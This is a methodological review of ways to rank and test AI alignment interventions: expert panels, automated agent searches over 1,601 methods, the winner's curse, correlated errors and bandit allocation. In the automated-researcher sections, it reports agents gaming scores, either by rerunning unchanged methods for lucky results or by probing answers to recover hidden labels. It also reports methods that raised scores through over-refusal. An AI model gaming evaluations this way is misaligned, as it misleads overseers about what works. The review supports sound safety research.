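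The 60 and 77 percent figures also come from different procedures. The human figure uses scores that researchers revised after talking to a partner, whereas each model answered alone. A more exact conclusion is that the models matched the labels less often than researchers who had discussed the proposals in pairs.

Baig and colleagues did not include that discussion when they had researchers compare AI-written proposals with human-written ones of about 500 words. The AI-written proposals won about half the time, but the researchers also agreed with each other only about half the time, so the result was weak evidence of which proposals were better. Baig and colleagues concluded that the reviewers had needed more time and a discussion stage.

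### Agreement and accuracy

TASTE measures whether a model agrees with a group of researchers. It cannot show whether the proposals they preferred would succeed, because the study did not carry them out.

In the scoring guide, the researchers' task was to act as mentors choosing projects for two fellows with four months and a computing budget, not to forecast experimental results. A project can be excellent even if it finds that an intervention doesn't work. Proposals that AI models rated as harder to complete and more novel also tended to receive better labels. A later section covers how reviewers treat novelty.

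Experts can agree because they share a mistaken belief. Suppose a team has 100 pairs of interventions against deception in AI agents. Its reviewers tend to prefer whichever intervention worked better on chatbots. Each reviewer follows this rule in 87 percent of pairs and departs from it at random in the rest. Two reviewers agree when both follow the rule or both depart from it, which happens with probability

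0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77

Now suppose that chatbot results are a poor guide to agents, and the rule picks the better intervention in only 40 percent of pairs. The probability that a reviewer is right is

0.87 × 0.4 + 0.13 × 0.6 ≈ 0.43

The reviewers agree as often as the TASTE researchers, but they are right less often than a coin toss would be. A majority vote of five would be right only 40 percent of the time, because voting removes most of the departures from the rule. If the rule were right in 90 percent of pairs instead, each reviewer would be right about 80 percent of the time, and they would agree just as often. A developer therefore can't judge its panel's accuracy from agreement alone.

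With the bad rule, a model that always chose the better intervention would match a reviewer only 43 percent of the time, which is below chance on a benchmark built from the reviewers' preferences. A low score on TASTE therefore isn't enough to show that a model is bad at predicting which interventions work.

Models look much better in a benchmark scored by experimental results. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn had models design a series of experiments on a fixed problem while a separate AI agent wrote the code. They compared how much computing power models and human experts needed to reach the same score. Across eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This result may not carry over to judging safety proposals in advance, because these were general AI research tasks with measurable scores and the models could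 learn from each experiment before designing the next.

Expert panels in the study by Wen, Si and colleagues did no better than chance at judging general machine-learning ideas, which is a reason for caution about expert judgment of safety proposals. In safety research, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that researchers' advance predictions for six experiments were fully correct about 40 percent of the time.

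### The 2024 survey of mitigations

An earlier survey has the same limitation on a larger scale. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 ways for AI companies to reduce risks. These mitigations covered more than alignment interventions, and many were company policies or outside checks. The experts said how much they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk, including disruption of critical sectors and harmful bias.

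Experts agreed most often that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective, with 70 to 91 percent agreeing depending on the risk. Harmlessness training, which teaches a model to avoid harmful answers, and unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge, both change the model itself. These two techniques ranked last for disruption of critical sectors, where about 37 percent of the experts agreed that each would be effective. For harmful bias, 51 percent agreed that harmlessness training would be effective.

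The survey recorded how effective experts thought the measures would be, with no test results to check their ratings against. Low agreement could reflect uncertainty as well as doubt that a technique would work. About 30 percent said they didn't know whether unlearning would help with disruption of critical sectors. Experts rated the measures on the assumption that the law would require them, companies would carry them out well and competent regulators would oversee them. Uuk and colleagues called for empirical evidence on how well the measures work. Their results are a useful record of expert opinion in 2024, but they contain no effect sizes that a developer could use in a prior.

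### From a panel's ranking to a prior

A developer can reasonably use a panel to identify clear favourites and clear rejects. In TASTE, when a researcher was confident after discussion and saw a large difference between proposals, other researchers usually shared that preference. The developer should treat proposals with smaller differences as tied and use cost or a cheap proxy test to choose between them. An exact ranking from 1 to 100 would imply much more knowledge than the panel has.

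Even a clear preference doesn't give the probability that an intervention will work. To estimate that, the developer has to compare past rankings with test results, including results for some proposals that the panel ranked low, because otherwise it can't find out whether those would have done just as well as the favourites.

Disagreement among reviewers can still help to set the width of the prior, if each reviewer forecasts the intervention's effect and gives a spread for that forecast. Giving every reviewer equal weight, the variance of the combined prior is

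average of the reviewers' own variances + variance of their best guesses

Suppose four reviewers forecast that an intervention will reduce deception by 6, 2, −1 and −3 points, each with a spread of 2. The average forecast is 1 point. Each reviewer's variance is 4 and the variance between their forecasts is 11.5, so the combined spread is √15.5, or about 3.9 points. For a second intervention, all four reviewers forecast 1 point with a spread of 2, so the combined spread is also 2.

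Both interventions have the same average forecast, so ranking by that average would tie them. If a test has 3 points of noise and the combined priors are roughly normal, the value-of-information formula gives a test value of about 0.81 points for the disputed intervention and 0.11 for the other. If the tests cost the same, the developer should usually test the disputed intervention first.

TASTE's overall scores would be a poor substitute for these forecasts because reviewers disagree for many reasons. Baig and colleagues used an AI model to classify the main cause of 129 disagreements:

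| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, practicality and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Uncertainty about how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

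Reviewers should forecast a technique's effect separately from judging how valuable the project is. Disagreement about the effect is a good reason to widen the prior, since an experiment could show who is right, but disagreement about importance shouldn't widen it, because no measured effect would settle the question. Reviewers should also correct any misreadings before recording their final forecasts, but they don't need to reach a consensus, since the remaining disagreement determines how much to widen the prior.

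Full agreement among reviewers doesn't justify a narrow prior either, because they may all be wrong in the same direction. A developer can estimate the typical size of such errors from its own records. Suppose that, after allowing for noise in the tests, the panel's average forecasts have typically missed the true effect by 3 points. The spread for the second intervention should then be about 3 points instead of 2, which raises the value of testing it from 0.11 to 0.44 points.

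## Automated alignment researchers: 1,601 methods tried

When a test takes half an hour on one GPU, a developer can run a hundred tests instead of asking a panel which ideas look best. In their August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues had AI agents propose and test 1,601 methods for correcting ten alignment failures. With so many tries, the agents found a high-scoring method for most failures. It was harder to tell how much of each score was luck and whether the method would work on other tests and models.

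### The search loop

Each failure had its own small target model and its own team of five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8. Before a team started, four other AI agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of known methods. The five agents then worked in parallel, each repeating the same steps:

1. The agent reads the survey and the team's scores so far, searches the web and ranks a few candidate methods.
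2. It writes a short paper about its first choice, which it cannot change after seeing the result.
3. Another AI model checks the code against the paper and the rules.
4. The agent trains the target model.
5. A separate program scores the trained model, and the agent shares the score and the code with its team.

The agents knew which benchmarks counted but never saw the questions. The rules also stopped them from copying a stronger model's answers, so most methods trained the target model partly on its own answers. Each agent still used forecasts to choose which of several candidates to test, but a bad choice wasted only half an hour.

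The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80, 80 and 10 percent of the gap to a perfect score on three benchmarks scored 40 percent. An ordinary average would have given it 57 percent.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, and 150 half-hour training runs at $3 per GPU-hour would add about $225. Excluding scoring, a whole search would therefore cost about as much as paying one human researcher for eight hours.

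### Results for ten failures

The table gives Chen and colleagues' results, including the best human idea for each of the seven failures that had one. Prompt injection means following instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output, and hallucination here means making claims that a given source doesn't support.

| Failure | Methods tried | Gap closed, agents' best | Gap closed, best human idea | Size of larger model |
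|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% | 0% | 2× |
| Deception | 163 | 82% | 68% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | 151 | 79% | 15% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% | 10% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% | 0% | 2× |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | – | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% | 23% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% | – | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% | – | 2× |
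| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% | 12% | 2× |

The counts add up to 1,660, more than the 1,601 written-up methods the researchers analysed. More tries did not mean more progress. The team with the fewest tries closed 96 percent of the gap, and the team with the most closed 26 percent.

On the hidden benchmark, the top-scoring method beat the original model for all ten failures. Some of the methods also had a downside. The one that nearly eliminated reward hacking lowered the model's maths score by 10 points, and it still passed the capability check.

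### Thirty ideas from 28 researchers

The human ideas came from 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years in the field, each of whom had published on at least one of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods for deception closed an average of 85 percent of the gap across several runs, while the average human idea closed 20 percent. Because this compares the best of many agent methods with the average of six human ideas, the 68 percent in the table is a better guide to what the human participants could do.

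Even comparing the best human idea with the agents' best is unfair to the human participants, who submitted their ideas without seeing any results. The agents saw a score after every try and could fix what had gone wrong. An idea scored zero if any one benchmark failed to improve, and participants had no chance to repair theirs. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 tries, while participants submitted at most seven ideas for any failure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge these problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

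A team of five agents took 6.4 hours on average, or 32 agent-hours, to beat the best human idea. On jailbreaks, it took 14.5 hours, even though the best human idea closed only 10 percent of the gap. So on several failures, the agents' early ideas were no better than the best human one, and the agents got ahead by testing and revising.

The two best ideas for reducing deception were also similar. Both trained the model to keep to its plain answer under pressure. The agents' version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true, which was meant to teach the model to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything the user says.

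### The winner's curse

The highest of 150 scores is likely to overstate how good that method is. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only because of normally distributed noise, the highest score would be, on average, about 2.65 standard deviations above the true value. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner would look about 8 points better than it is. The best of six equally good human ideas, each scored as the average of three training runs, would look only about 2 points better than it is. That 6-point difference would explain less than half of the 14-point difference on deception.

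When methods differ in quality, the winner owes less to luck. If the true effects have a standard deviation of s and the noise has a standard deviation of e, the best of 150 scores overstates the winner's true effect by an average of

2.65 × e²/√(s² + e²)

With 3 points of noise, the overstatement is about 2.3 points if s is 10 and about 5.6 points if s is 3. The winner's curse is therefore worse when the methods are nearly the same. This often happens late in a search, when agents are adjusting a method that already works.

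Some agents deliberately exploited the noise. Chen and colleagues classified 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of them the agent reran an unchanged method hoping for a higher score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model" in its reasoning. With 3 points of noise, the best of ten scores for the same model would be about 4.6 points too high on average. Only one of the 39 reached the top three in its search, and the researchers never chose one as a final method. Ranking methods by their average score instead of their highest would remove the incentive to rerun them. It would not help when an agent honestly tests ten slightly different versions of one method, which inflates the best score by almost as much.

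The remedy is to score the winner again on fresh data. Suppose a method scores 82 and 5 of those points are luck. The noise in a new test averages zero, so the expected new score is 77. After 150 runs, retesting one method a few times adds little work.

Testing on new questions is enough if the developer plans to deploy the exact model it tested, because that model keeps any advantage from a lucky seed. If the developer plans to use the method on another model, it should also retrain with a new seed before trusting the score.

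### What fresh tests showed

Chen and colleagues used two sets of fresh tests. For each failure, they chose the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark. Its score on that benchmark may also be slightly too high, because they used the score to choose it. They then tested the chosen method with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. A judge scores the worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. The chosen methods beat the original models on almost every failure and length of conversation.

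For two failures, the researchers also used Petri to test methods from lower down the ranking.

| Model tested | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method at the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

For deception, the top-ranked method was no safer than one from the middle of the ranking, and for prompt injection it was only slightly safer. One method near the bottom of the ranking had a small positive benchmark score but made the model more deceptive than it was before training.

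Four methods per failure are too few to show the exact pattern. Chen and colleagues suggest that there may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, that small models may not be able to get much safer, or that progress may continue too slowly for this test to detect. Luck among the top scores would have a similar effect. Whatever the cause, a developer with such a ranking could reasonably treat many of the methods in its upper half as tied and choose among them by side effects.

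Testing on fresh questions from the same benchmark would not reveal that a method works only on that benchmark. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, and the team's winning method closed 71 percent of the gap. The same method closed 2 percent of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark, and on a third it made the model worse by 12 percent of the gap.

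In a larger version for jailbreaks, three teams trained and scored 453 methods in total, with each team using a different benchmark. Each team's winner improved the benchmark it was scored on, but its average effect on three other benchmarks was almost zero. Some methods got high scores by making the model refuse harmless requests, and a separate check was needed to catch this. Running more methods on one benchmark would not have solved either problem. A developer would do better to test fewer methods and score each on several benchmarks.

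### Small models as proxy tests

Testing on small models was itself a proxy for testing on larger ones. When Chen and colleagues applied the method chosen for each failure to a larger model, it still improved the score on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. In four of those cases the larger model came from a different family, so those methods did not depend on features specific to one family.

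This is good evidence that small models can help find methods that work on models a few times larger. It doesn't show that methods rank in the same order on the larger models, because the researchers tried only one method per failure on a larger model. A developer could check this by testing five methods from different parts of the ranking at the larger size.

Searching directly on large models is possible but expensive. In two further experiments, 12 agents with eight GPUs each spent a week training a 32-billion-parameter model to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once, and another 12 did the same with a 72-billion-parameter model. Each search had 16,128 GPU-hours available, worth about $48,000 at $3 an hour. The agents submitted 341 versions of the smaller model, or one for every 47 GPU-hours available. A test in the main study took half a GPU-hour of training.

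Both searches stopped improving before the week was over. The best version of the 72-billion-parameter model came 80 hours before the end, and the next 112 versions were no better. Computing for those 80 hours cost about $23,000. Nobody could have known then that the search had already found its best result, but the lack of progress was a reason to ask whether another day was worth the cost.

These searches also showed a form of the winner's curse in safety checks. The researchers rejected any version that refused significantly more harmless requests than the original model. The highest-scoring version of the 32-billion-parameter model reached 48.0, more than twice the winner's 21.6, but failed this check. Both winners barely passed it. Choosing the highest-scoring model that passes tends to select one near the limit, where noise affects which models pass. The winner's true refusal rate is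 therefore likely to be higher than measured, and a developer should repeat the check with new conversations before deployment.

In an early trial on a commercial model, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an unfinished version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It tested more than 50 sets of training data in 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The comparison is biased in the agent's favour, because the agent optimised for the Petri score throughout its search.

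### How the agents spent their tries

Most methods followed the approach that dominated the literature on each failure. 98 percent of sycophancy methods shared one approach, and 95 percent of power-seeking methods used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. But on jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents switched from training models to imitate good answers to using preference optimisation about halfway through, once it was scoring better.

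Chen and colleagues sorted the methods into families and measured how evenly each team spread its tries among them. On average, the spread stayed level or narrowed slightly as scores rose, so breadth of search did not predict success. This isn't strong evidence against a broad search, because the easiest gains also come early. The average team reached about 80 percent of its final score in the first quarter of its run.

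The type of training seems to have mattered more than the number of tries. In an experiment on sycophancy, one team could use any training data but could only train the model to imitate given answers. It proposed more methods than any other team but closed only 4.5 percent of the gap. Another team could also train the model to stay close to the outputs of a frozen copy of itself, and it closed 18.7 percent. A team with no restrictions closed 26.4 percent. Each figure comes from one run on one failure, but the results give developers some reason to try several types of training before testing many datasets with one of them.

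Human ideas did not improve the search. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. In a separate experiment on jailbreaks, they gave each of the five agents on a team a different human idea. These teams began with a wider range of methods than teams that shared one idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, most of the methods came from the same family.

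Requiring novelty had mixed results. In two extra runs, one for sycophancy and one for power seeking, agents could test a method only if an AI judge rated it above 60 out of 100 for how much it would surprise a researcher who knew the literature. On the scored benchmarks, the novel methods beat the usual ones for sycophancy and matched them for power seeking. In the Petri audit, the novel method for power seeking was much safer than the usual one, but the novel method for sycophancy was worse than the usual one and barely better than no training. With only one run for each failure, these differences could be due to chance. A novelty rule could still offset reviewers' bias against unfamiliar ideas, which a later section covers.

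### Different starting points in the weak-to-strong study

Assigning directions did seem to help in an earlier Anthropic study. In April 2026, Wen and colleagues had nine agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. This resembles humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers. If those two levels were 60 and 80 percent accuracy, a score of 0.23 would mean about 65 percent and a score of 0.97 about 79 percent.

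Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so the winner's curse affects the 0.97 too. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next generation. Agents also changed individual answers to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct labels. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions prevented such tricks only when the limit was as strict as around ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work.

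Results on new tasks are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was still twice the human baseline. Another leading method scored 0.75 on maths but made the model worse at coding. It relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code. There was no significant gain on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, possibly because the way of drawing out the model's own judgments was too simple. The August study's success at two to five times the original size therefore doesn't guarantee success at commercial scale.

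Each of the nine agents began with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools (which examine a model's internal workings) or giving some training examples more weight. A second team of nine, which had no assigned directions, soon converged on a few similar ideas and progressed more slowly, but still reached almost three times the human baseline. Wen and colleagues ran only one team of each kind, so some of the difference may be luck.

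The August study had far more runs and found no such benefit, but it gave agents detailed proposals instead of vague directions. During development, Wen and colleagues had also tried giving agents a list of specific ideas. This worked much worse than vague directions, partly because the agents used up computing time on ideas that failed. A developer could therefore assign each agent a broad kind of intervention, with the version to pursue chosen based on early results.

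### Correlated errors

Fresh data corrects errors that vary from test to test, but automated studies may also share errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives several reasons to expect this, even if no agent is trying to mislead anyone. Copies of one AI model have the same training and may make the same mistakes. Human reviewers can share biases, and many studies may depend on one method or assumption. The paper gives the example of ten studies that all find a model safe but rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If the theory is wrong, the ten results are much weaker evidence than they seem.

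Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an intervention has left a model deceptive in long tasks. The developer runs ten automated studies, each of which would miss deception half the time and never gives a false alarm. If the errors are independent and all ten studies find nothing, the chance that the model is deceptive falls to about 0.1 percent.

Now suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that all ten studies share a false assumption, such as that deception would show up in short conversations, and that they would then all miss it. The chance that they all find nothing in a deceptive model is

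0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.101

After ten clean results, the chance that the model is deceptive is

0.101/(0.101 + 1) ≈ 0.092

That 9.2 percent chance is about 90 times what the developer would calculate by treating the studies as independent. An eleventh study of the same kind would reduce it only to 9.1 percent. A study that did not depend on the assumption would reduce it to 4.8 percent, even if it also missed deception half the time. A developer should therefore prefer a different kind of test to another study of the same kind, even when the two look equally accurate on their own.

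Chen and colleagues reply that their task is comparatively safe to automate because benchmarks chosen in advance, rather than open-ended human judgment, determine whether a method works. This is a reasonable defence against an agent that talks a reviewer into accepting a bad result, but a less convincing one against shared errors, because Claude models proposed the methods, checked the code, invented the Petri scenarios and judged the conversations. The teams also converged on familiar methods, which shows how alike the agents' choices can be, though it doesn't prove that the scores share an error. To reduce the risk, a developer could use a model from another company as the judge and have people read some of the conversations.

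### When a test takes days

The agents could try 150 methods because each test was short. Tests for failures that emerge only after days of work must run much longer. A test that takes three days on eight GPUs costs about $1,700, so 150 of them would cost about $260,000, compared with $225 for 150 half-hour tests.

For such cases, Chen and colleagues propose training a forecaster to predict whether an intervention will work, so that the long experiments go to the most promising ideas. They also want to predict better when to stop an experiment early and which short tests can replace long ones. At the price Wang and colleagues paid, forecasts for all 150 methods would cost about $60. Testing the 20 with the best forecasts would then cost about $35,000. Forecasts of machine-learning results already seem accurate enough to help choose such a shortlist, though not to replace the tests. A shortlist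 also reduces the winner's curse. With 3 points of noise, the top scorer among 20 equally good methods would score about 5.6 points too high, compared with 8 points for the top scorer among 150.

The agents' records could help train the forecaster. Each method, whether it failed or succeeded, has a paper that describes it in detail, which the agent wrote before seeing the result. But nearly all the records on sycophancy describe one approach. A forecaster trained on them might learn to rank versions of that approach while learning almost nothing about the alternatives. It would also have learned from half-hour tests on small models, which may be poor guides to failures that take days to appear. Before relying on its forecasts, a developer would need to run some long tests of other approaches, including a few that the forecaster ranked low.

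## Adaptive testing of AI agents: bandit methods

After shortlisting interventions to test, a developer has to decide how many training runs to give each one. Dividing the runs equally may be inefficient, because after a few runs some interventions will look much worse than others, and their remaining runs might be more useful elsewhere. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts and can learn about a machine only by playing it. Here each intervention is a machine and each training run is one play.

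### Earning or choosing

The gambler may want to win as much as possible while playing, so every play on a worse machine adds to the regret. Or the gambler may only want to find out which machine is best, so only the final choice matters. This second problem is called best-arm identification. *Cost-Aware Multi-Objective Bandits* (Xue, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies both problems for language-model settings such as prompts. The first problem applies to a service that keeps choosing settings while it runs, and the second to a team that tests settings before release.

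Choosing an intervention to deploy is usually a best-arm problem, where the aim is to find the best option by the end of testing. If a test model lies to a simulated user, nobody is harmed, and a run with a bad intervention costs no more than a run with a good one. Getting good results during testing matters only when the developer experiments on real users.

The two aims can require very different tests. Suppose a developer has 20 runs to divide between two interventions, scores vary between runs of the same intervention with a standard deviation of 3 points, and intervention A looks better at first. A gambler trying to win would mostly play A. If A gets 19 runs and B gets one, the estimated difference between them has a standard error of 3.1 points. With ten runs each, it is 1.3 points. The developer needs more runs on B, even though B looks worse, to find out whether A is really better.

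*Learning with a Budget* (2026) describes two forms of best-arm identification. In the fixed-budget form, which applies to a developer with 64 runs, the aim is to maximize the chance of choosing the best arm in a given number of trials. In the fixed-confidence form, trials continue until that chance reaches a set level, such as 95 percent.

### Thompson sampling and the top-two rule

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is a simple rule for earning well during the trials:

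1. Start with a prior for the effect of each intervention.
2. Draw one random value from each intervention's current distribution.
3. Run the intervention with the highest draw.
4. Update that intervention's distribution with the result, and return to step 2.

An intervention with a low average but a wide spread will sometimes produce the highest draw, so the rule still runs it occasionally. The chance that the rule runs a given intervention equals that intervention's current probability of being the best.

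This becomes a problem when the aim is to choose the best intervention. Once one intervention has a 95 percent chance of being the best, the rule tests anything else only about once in 20 runs, so the remaining doubt takes a long time to resolve. *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification* (Russo, 2016) proposed a small change to step 3. The experimenter tosses a coin. On heads, they run the intervention with the highest draw, as before. On tails, they repeat the draws until a different intervention has the highest draw, and run that one.

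Suppose three interventions have 90, 9 and 1 percent chances of being the best. Thompson sampling gives them those same shares of the next runs. The top-two rule gives them about 50, 45 and 5 percent, so nearly all the runs go toward comparing the top two.

Russo simulated five options that succeeded 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent of the time. Thompson sampling needed over 60 percent more trials than the top-two rule to become 95 percent confident of the best option, and over 250 percent more to become 99 percent confident. The top-two rule also needed fewer than half as many trials as equal division. *Top Two Algorithms Revisited* (Jourdan, Degenne and colleagues, 2022) proved that the experimenter can skip the first draw and make the leader whichever option has the best average so far. Its results also cover scores with upper and lower limits, such as benchmark percentages.

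Both rules use each result to choose the next run. That is awkward when a run takes three days and the developer has enough processors for 16 runs at once. A method that works in rounds is easier to schedule.

### Successive halving with 16 interventions and 64 runs

Successive halving tests every option a little, drops the worse half, doubles the number of new trials for each survivor and repeats. With 16 interventions and 64 runs, the schedule is:

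| Round | Interventions left | New runs each | Runs used in round | Total runs per survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 15 |

Under equal division, every intervention would get four runs. With 3 points of noise, each average would have a standard error of 1.5 points. Under the halving schedule, each finalist gets 15 runs and has a standard error of about 0.8 points, but the schedule eliminates eight interventions after one run each.

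Suppose one intervention reduces deception by 4 points and the other 15 do nothing. Equal division finds the good one 79 percent of the time. Halving finds it 84 percent of the time if, to simplify the calculation, the developer judges each round only on its new runs. The good intervention then survives the first round with probability 0.90, the second with 0.96 and the third with 0.99, and wins the last with probability above 0.99. Equal division would need about 75 runs to do as well. Developers would normally count the earlier runs too, which should improve halving's success rate a little more.

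About two-thirds of halving's failures happen in the first round, so a developer worried about losing a good intervention should use more runs in that round. For example, it could test all 16 interventions twice, the best eight twice more, the best four twice more and the best two four more times, ranking them after each round on all their runs so far. This schedule also takes 64 runs.

Halving also reduces the winner's curse. If all 16 interventions were equally good, equal division would overstate the winner's effect by about 2.6 points. In the halving schedule, the winner's last eight runs would overstate it by only about 0.6 points, because they exclude its lucky results from earlier rounds.

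### How a forecast enters, and what a wrong one does

In all these methods, a forecast can work like a number of imaginary runs. A forecast with a spread of s influences the posterior mean as much as e²/s² runs, where e is the noise in each run. If the noise is 3 points, a forecast with a spread of 2 points counts as 2.25 runs, and one with a spread of 1 point counts as nine.

Suppose an intervention reduces deception by 4 points, but the developer forecasts zero. Its main rival has a well-established effect of 2 points. If the forecast has a spread of 2 and the runs average 4 points, the intervention's posterior mean overtakes the rival's after three runs. If the spread is 1, it takes ten runs, but in the schedule above an intervention has had only seven by the last cut. A developer that ranked interventions by posterior mean could then drop this one before it had enough runs to outweigh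 the forecast. Thompson sampling never drops an intervention, but it would rarely choose this one, so the ten runs could take a very long time to accumulate.

In *Provably Reduced Sample Cost in Prior-Guided Hyperparameter Optimization*, Hennig, Brandt and colleagues (2026) tested how much a prior helps halving and how much a bad one hurts it. They searched among 256 candidates, which in the real benchmark were settings for training a neural network. After every round, their method updates a forecast of each candidate's final score and keeps the better half. It stops early if the forecasts and results together make the best candidate clear enough.

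| Prior | Simulated problem (evaluations) | Real benchmark (evaluations) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary halving) | 1,150 | About 1,150 |
| Accurate ranking | 256 | About 750 |

The accurate prior cut the budget by roughly 80 percent in the simulation and 35 percent on the real benchmark, with almost no loss in quality. With a prior that ranked the candidates in reverse order, the search ran for about as long as ordinary halving and found a similarly good candidate.

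This robustness depends on the method testing all 256 candidates in the first round, so that even those with terrible forecasts produced some evidence. A developer that uses a forecast to cut 100 ideas to 20 before testing any of them lacks this protection. When first tests take few resources, it is safer to use the forecast to decide how many runs an idea gets than whether it gets any.

### Searching for failures in an airline agent

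The best-known recent use of bandit methods in testing AI agents is *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026), which divided trials among test scenarios for a single agent rather than among interventions. The agent ran on GPT-4o and handled airline bookings for a simulated customer. Its behavior varied from trial to trial, so each scenario had to be repeated to test it properly. Some scenarios were also far more important than others, since a failed payment matters more than a failed flight search.

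The researchers gave each of 70 scenarios an impact score from 1, for looking up information, to 5, for an action the agent couldn't undo. Their rule is a form of Thompson sampling. For each scenario, it draws a failure probability from the current distribution, multiplies it by the impact score and runs the scenario with the highest product. In the full version, a statistical model also predicts failures from features of the scenario, such as whether it involves a payment. The rule uses this prediction as a prior with the same weight as two observed trials.

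Maji and Ghose Chowdhury replayed 824 recorded trials in random order to compare rules. They weighted each failure by its impact score. The table gives each rule's total as a share of what an allocator that knew every result in advance would have found.

| Rule | 50 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 25% | 37% | 81% |
| Highest failure rate so far | 67% | 70% | 99.9% |
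| Highest failure rate × impact | 82% | 83% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling × impact | 82% | 90% | 99.7% |
| The same, with predicted failures | 86% | 90% | 99.7% |

With 50 trials, 6 percent of the total, the full rule found 86 percent of what was possible, about 3.5 times as much as equal division (215.4 against 62.2). Equal division used 34 percent of its trials on scenarios that failed in no recording, compared with less than 3 percent for the full rule.

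Most of this advantage doesn't require Thompson sampling. A simple rule that multiplies the failure rate so far by the impact score reached 82 percent. Adding the prior to Thompson sampling improved its result by only 4 points, a benefit that was statistically clear at 50 and 100 trials but disappeared with larger budgets. Thompson sampling was clearly better than the simple rule at 300 and 500 trials.

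The yield also counts every repeat of a failure in the same scenario. An agent that fails the same refund ten times may have only one fault, but those failures add as much to the total as ten different faults of equal impact. A developer looking for new problems might stop testing a scenario after it has failed two or three times. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a wrong impact score could leave an important scenario with too few trials, and that a scenario with few trials can't be assumed safe because it hasn't been properly examined.

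A developer could still use such a search before choosing interventions, to find out which failures need one. It would then have to retest the original agent alongside the modified ones, because some scenarios will have failed by chance during the search and would seem to improve even if an intervention did nothing.

### Measuring reliability with fewer answers

Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, also divided trials among test questions, but to measure a system's reliability. They estimated how many questions in a benchmark the system would get right more than, say, 90 percent of the time. At each step, the method chooses the question whose next answer should most reduce the uncertainty in that count, so it soon stops repeating questions the system nearly always gets wrong.

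On two benchmarks for AI agents, the method needed 43 to 44 percent fewer answers than asking every question equally often. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, it needed 54 to 84 percent fewer when the threshold was a refusal rate of 80 percent or lower. At a threshold of 95 percent, it saved no answers, because the model refused nearly all the requests almost every time, so they all needed many answers.

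The choice of prior mattered most when there were few answers. Kher and colleagues tried five priors and compared the average error under each. On a benchmark of 27 web-search questions, the average errors under the best and worst priors differed by 4.2 questions when the budget averaged two answers per question, and by 2.6 when it averaged five. On JailbreakBench, the difference was still about 70 requests out of 100 with five answers per request.

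The high threshold explains why the prior had so much influence there. Suppose a researcher begins with a uniform prior, under which every refusal rate is equally likely, and the model refuses a request five times out of five. The chance that its true refusal rate is above 95 percent is

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26

It takes 58 refusals in a row to raise that chance to 95 percent. With only five answers, the conclusion depends mainly on the researcher's prior beliefs. A developer that needs very high reliability should therefore report its result under several priors, or collect enough answers that the prior doesn't matter.

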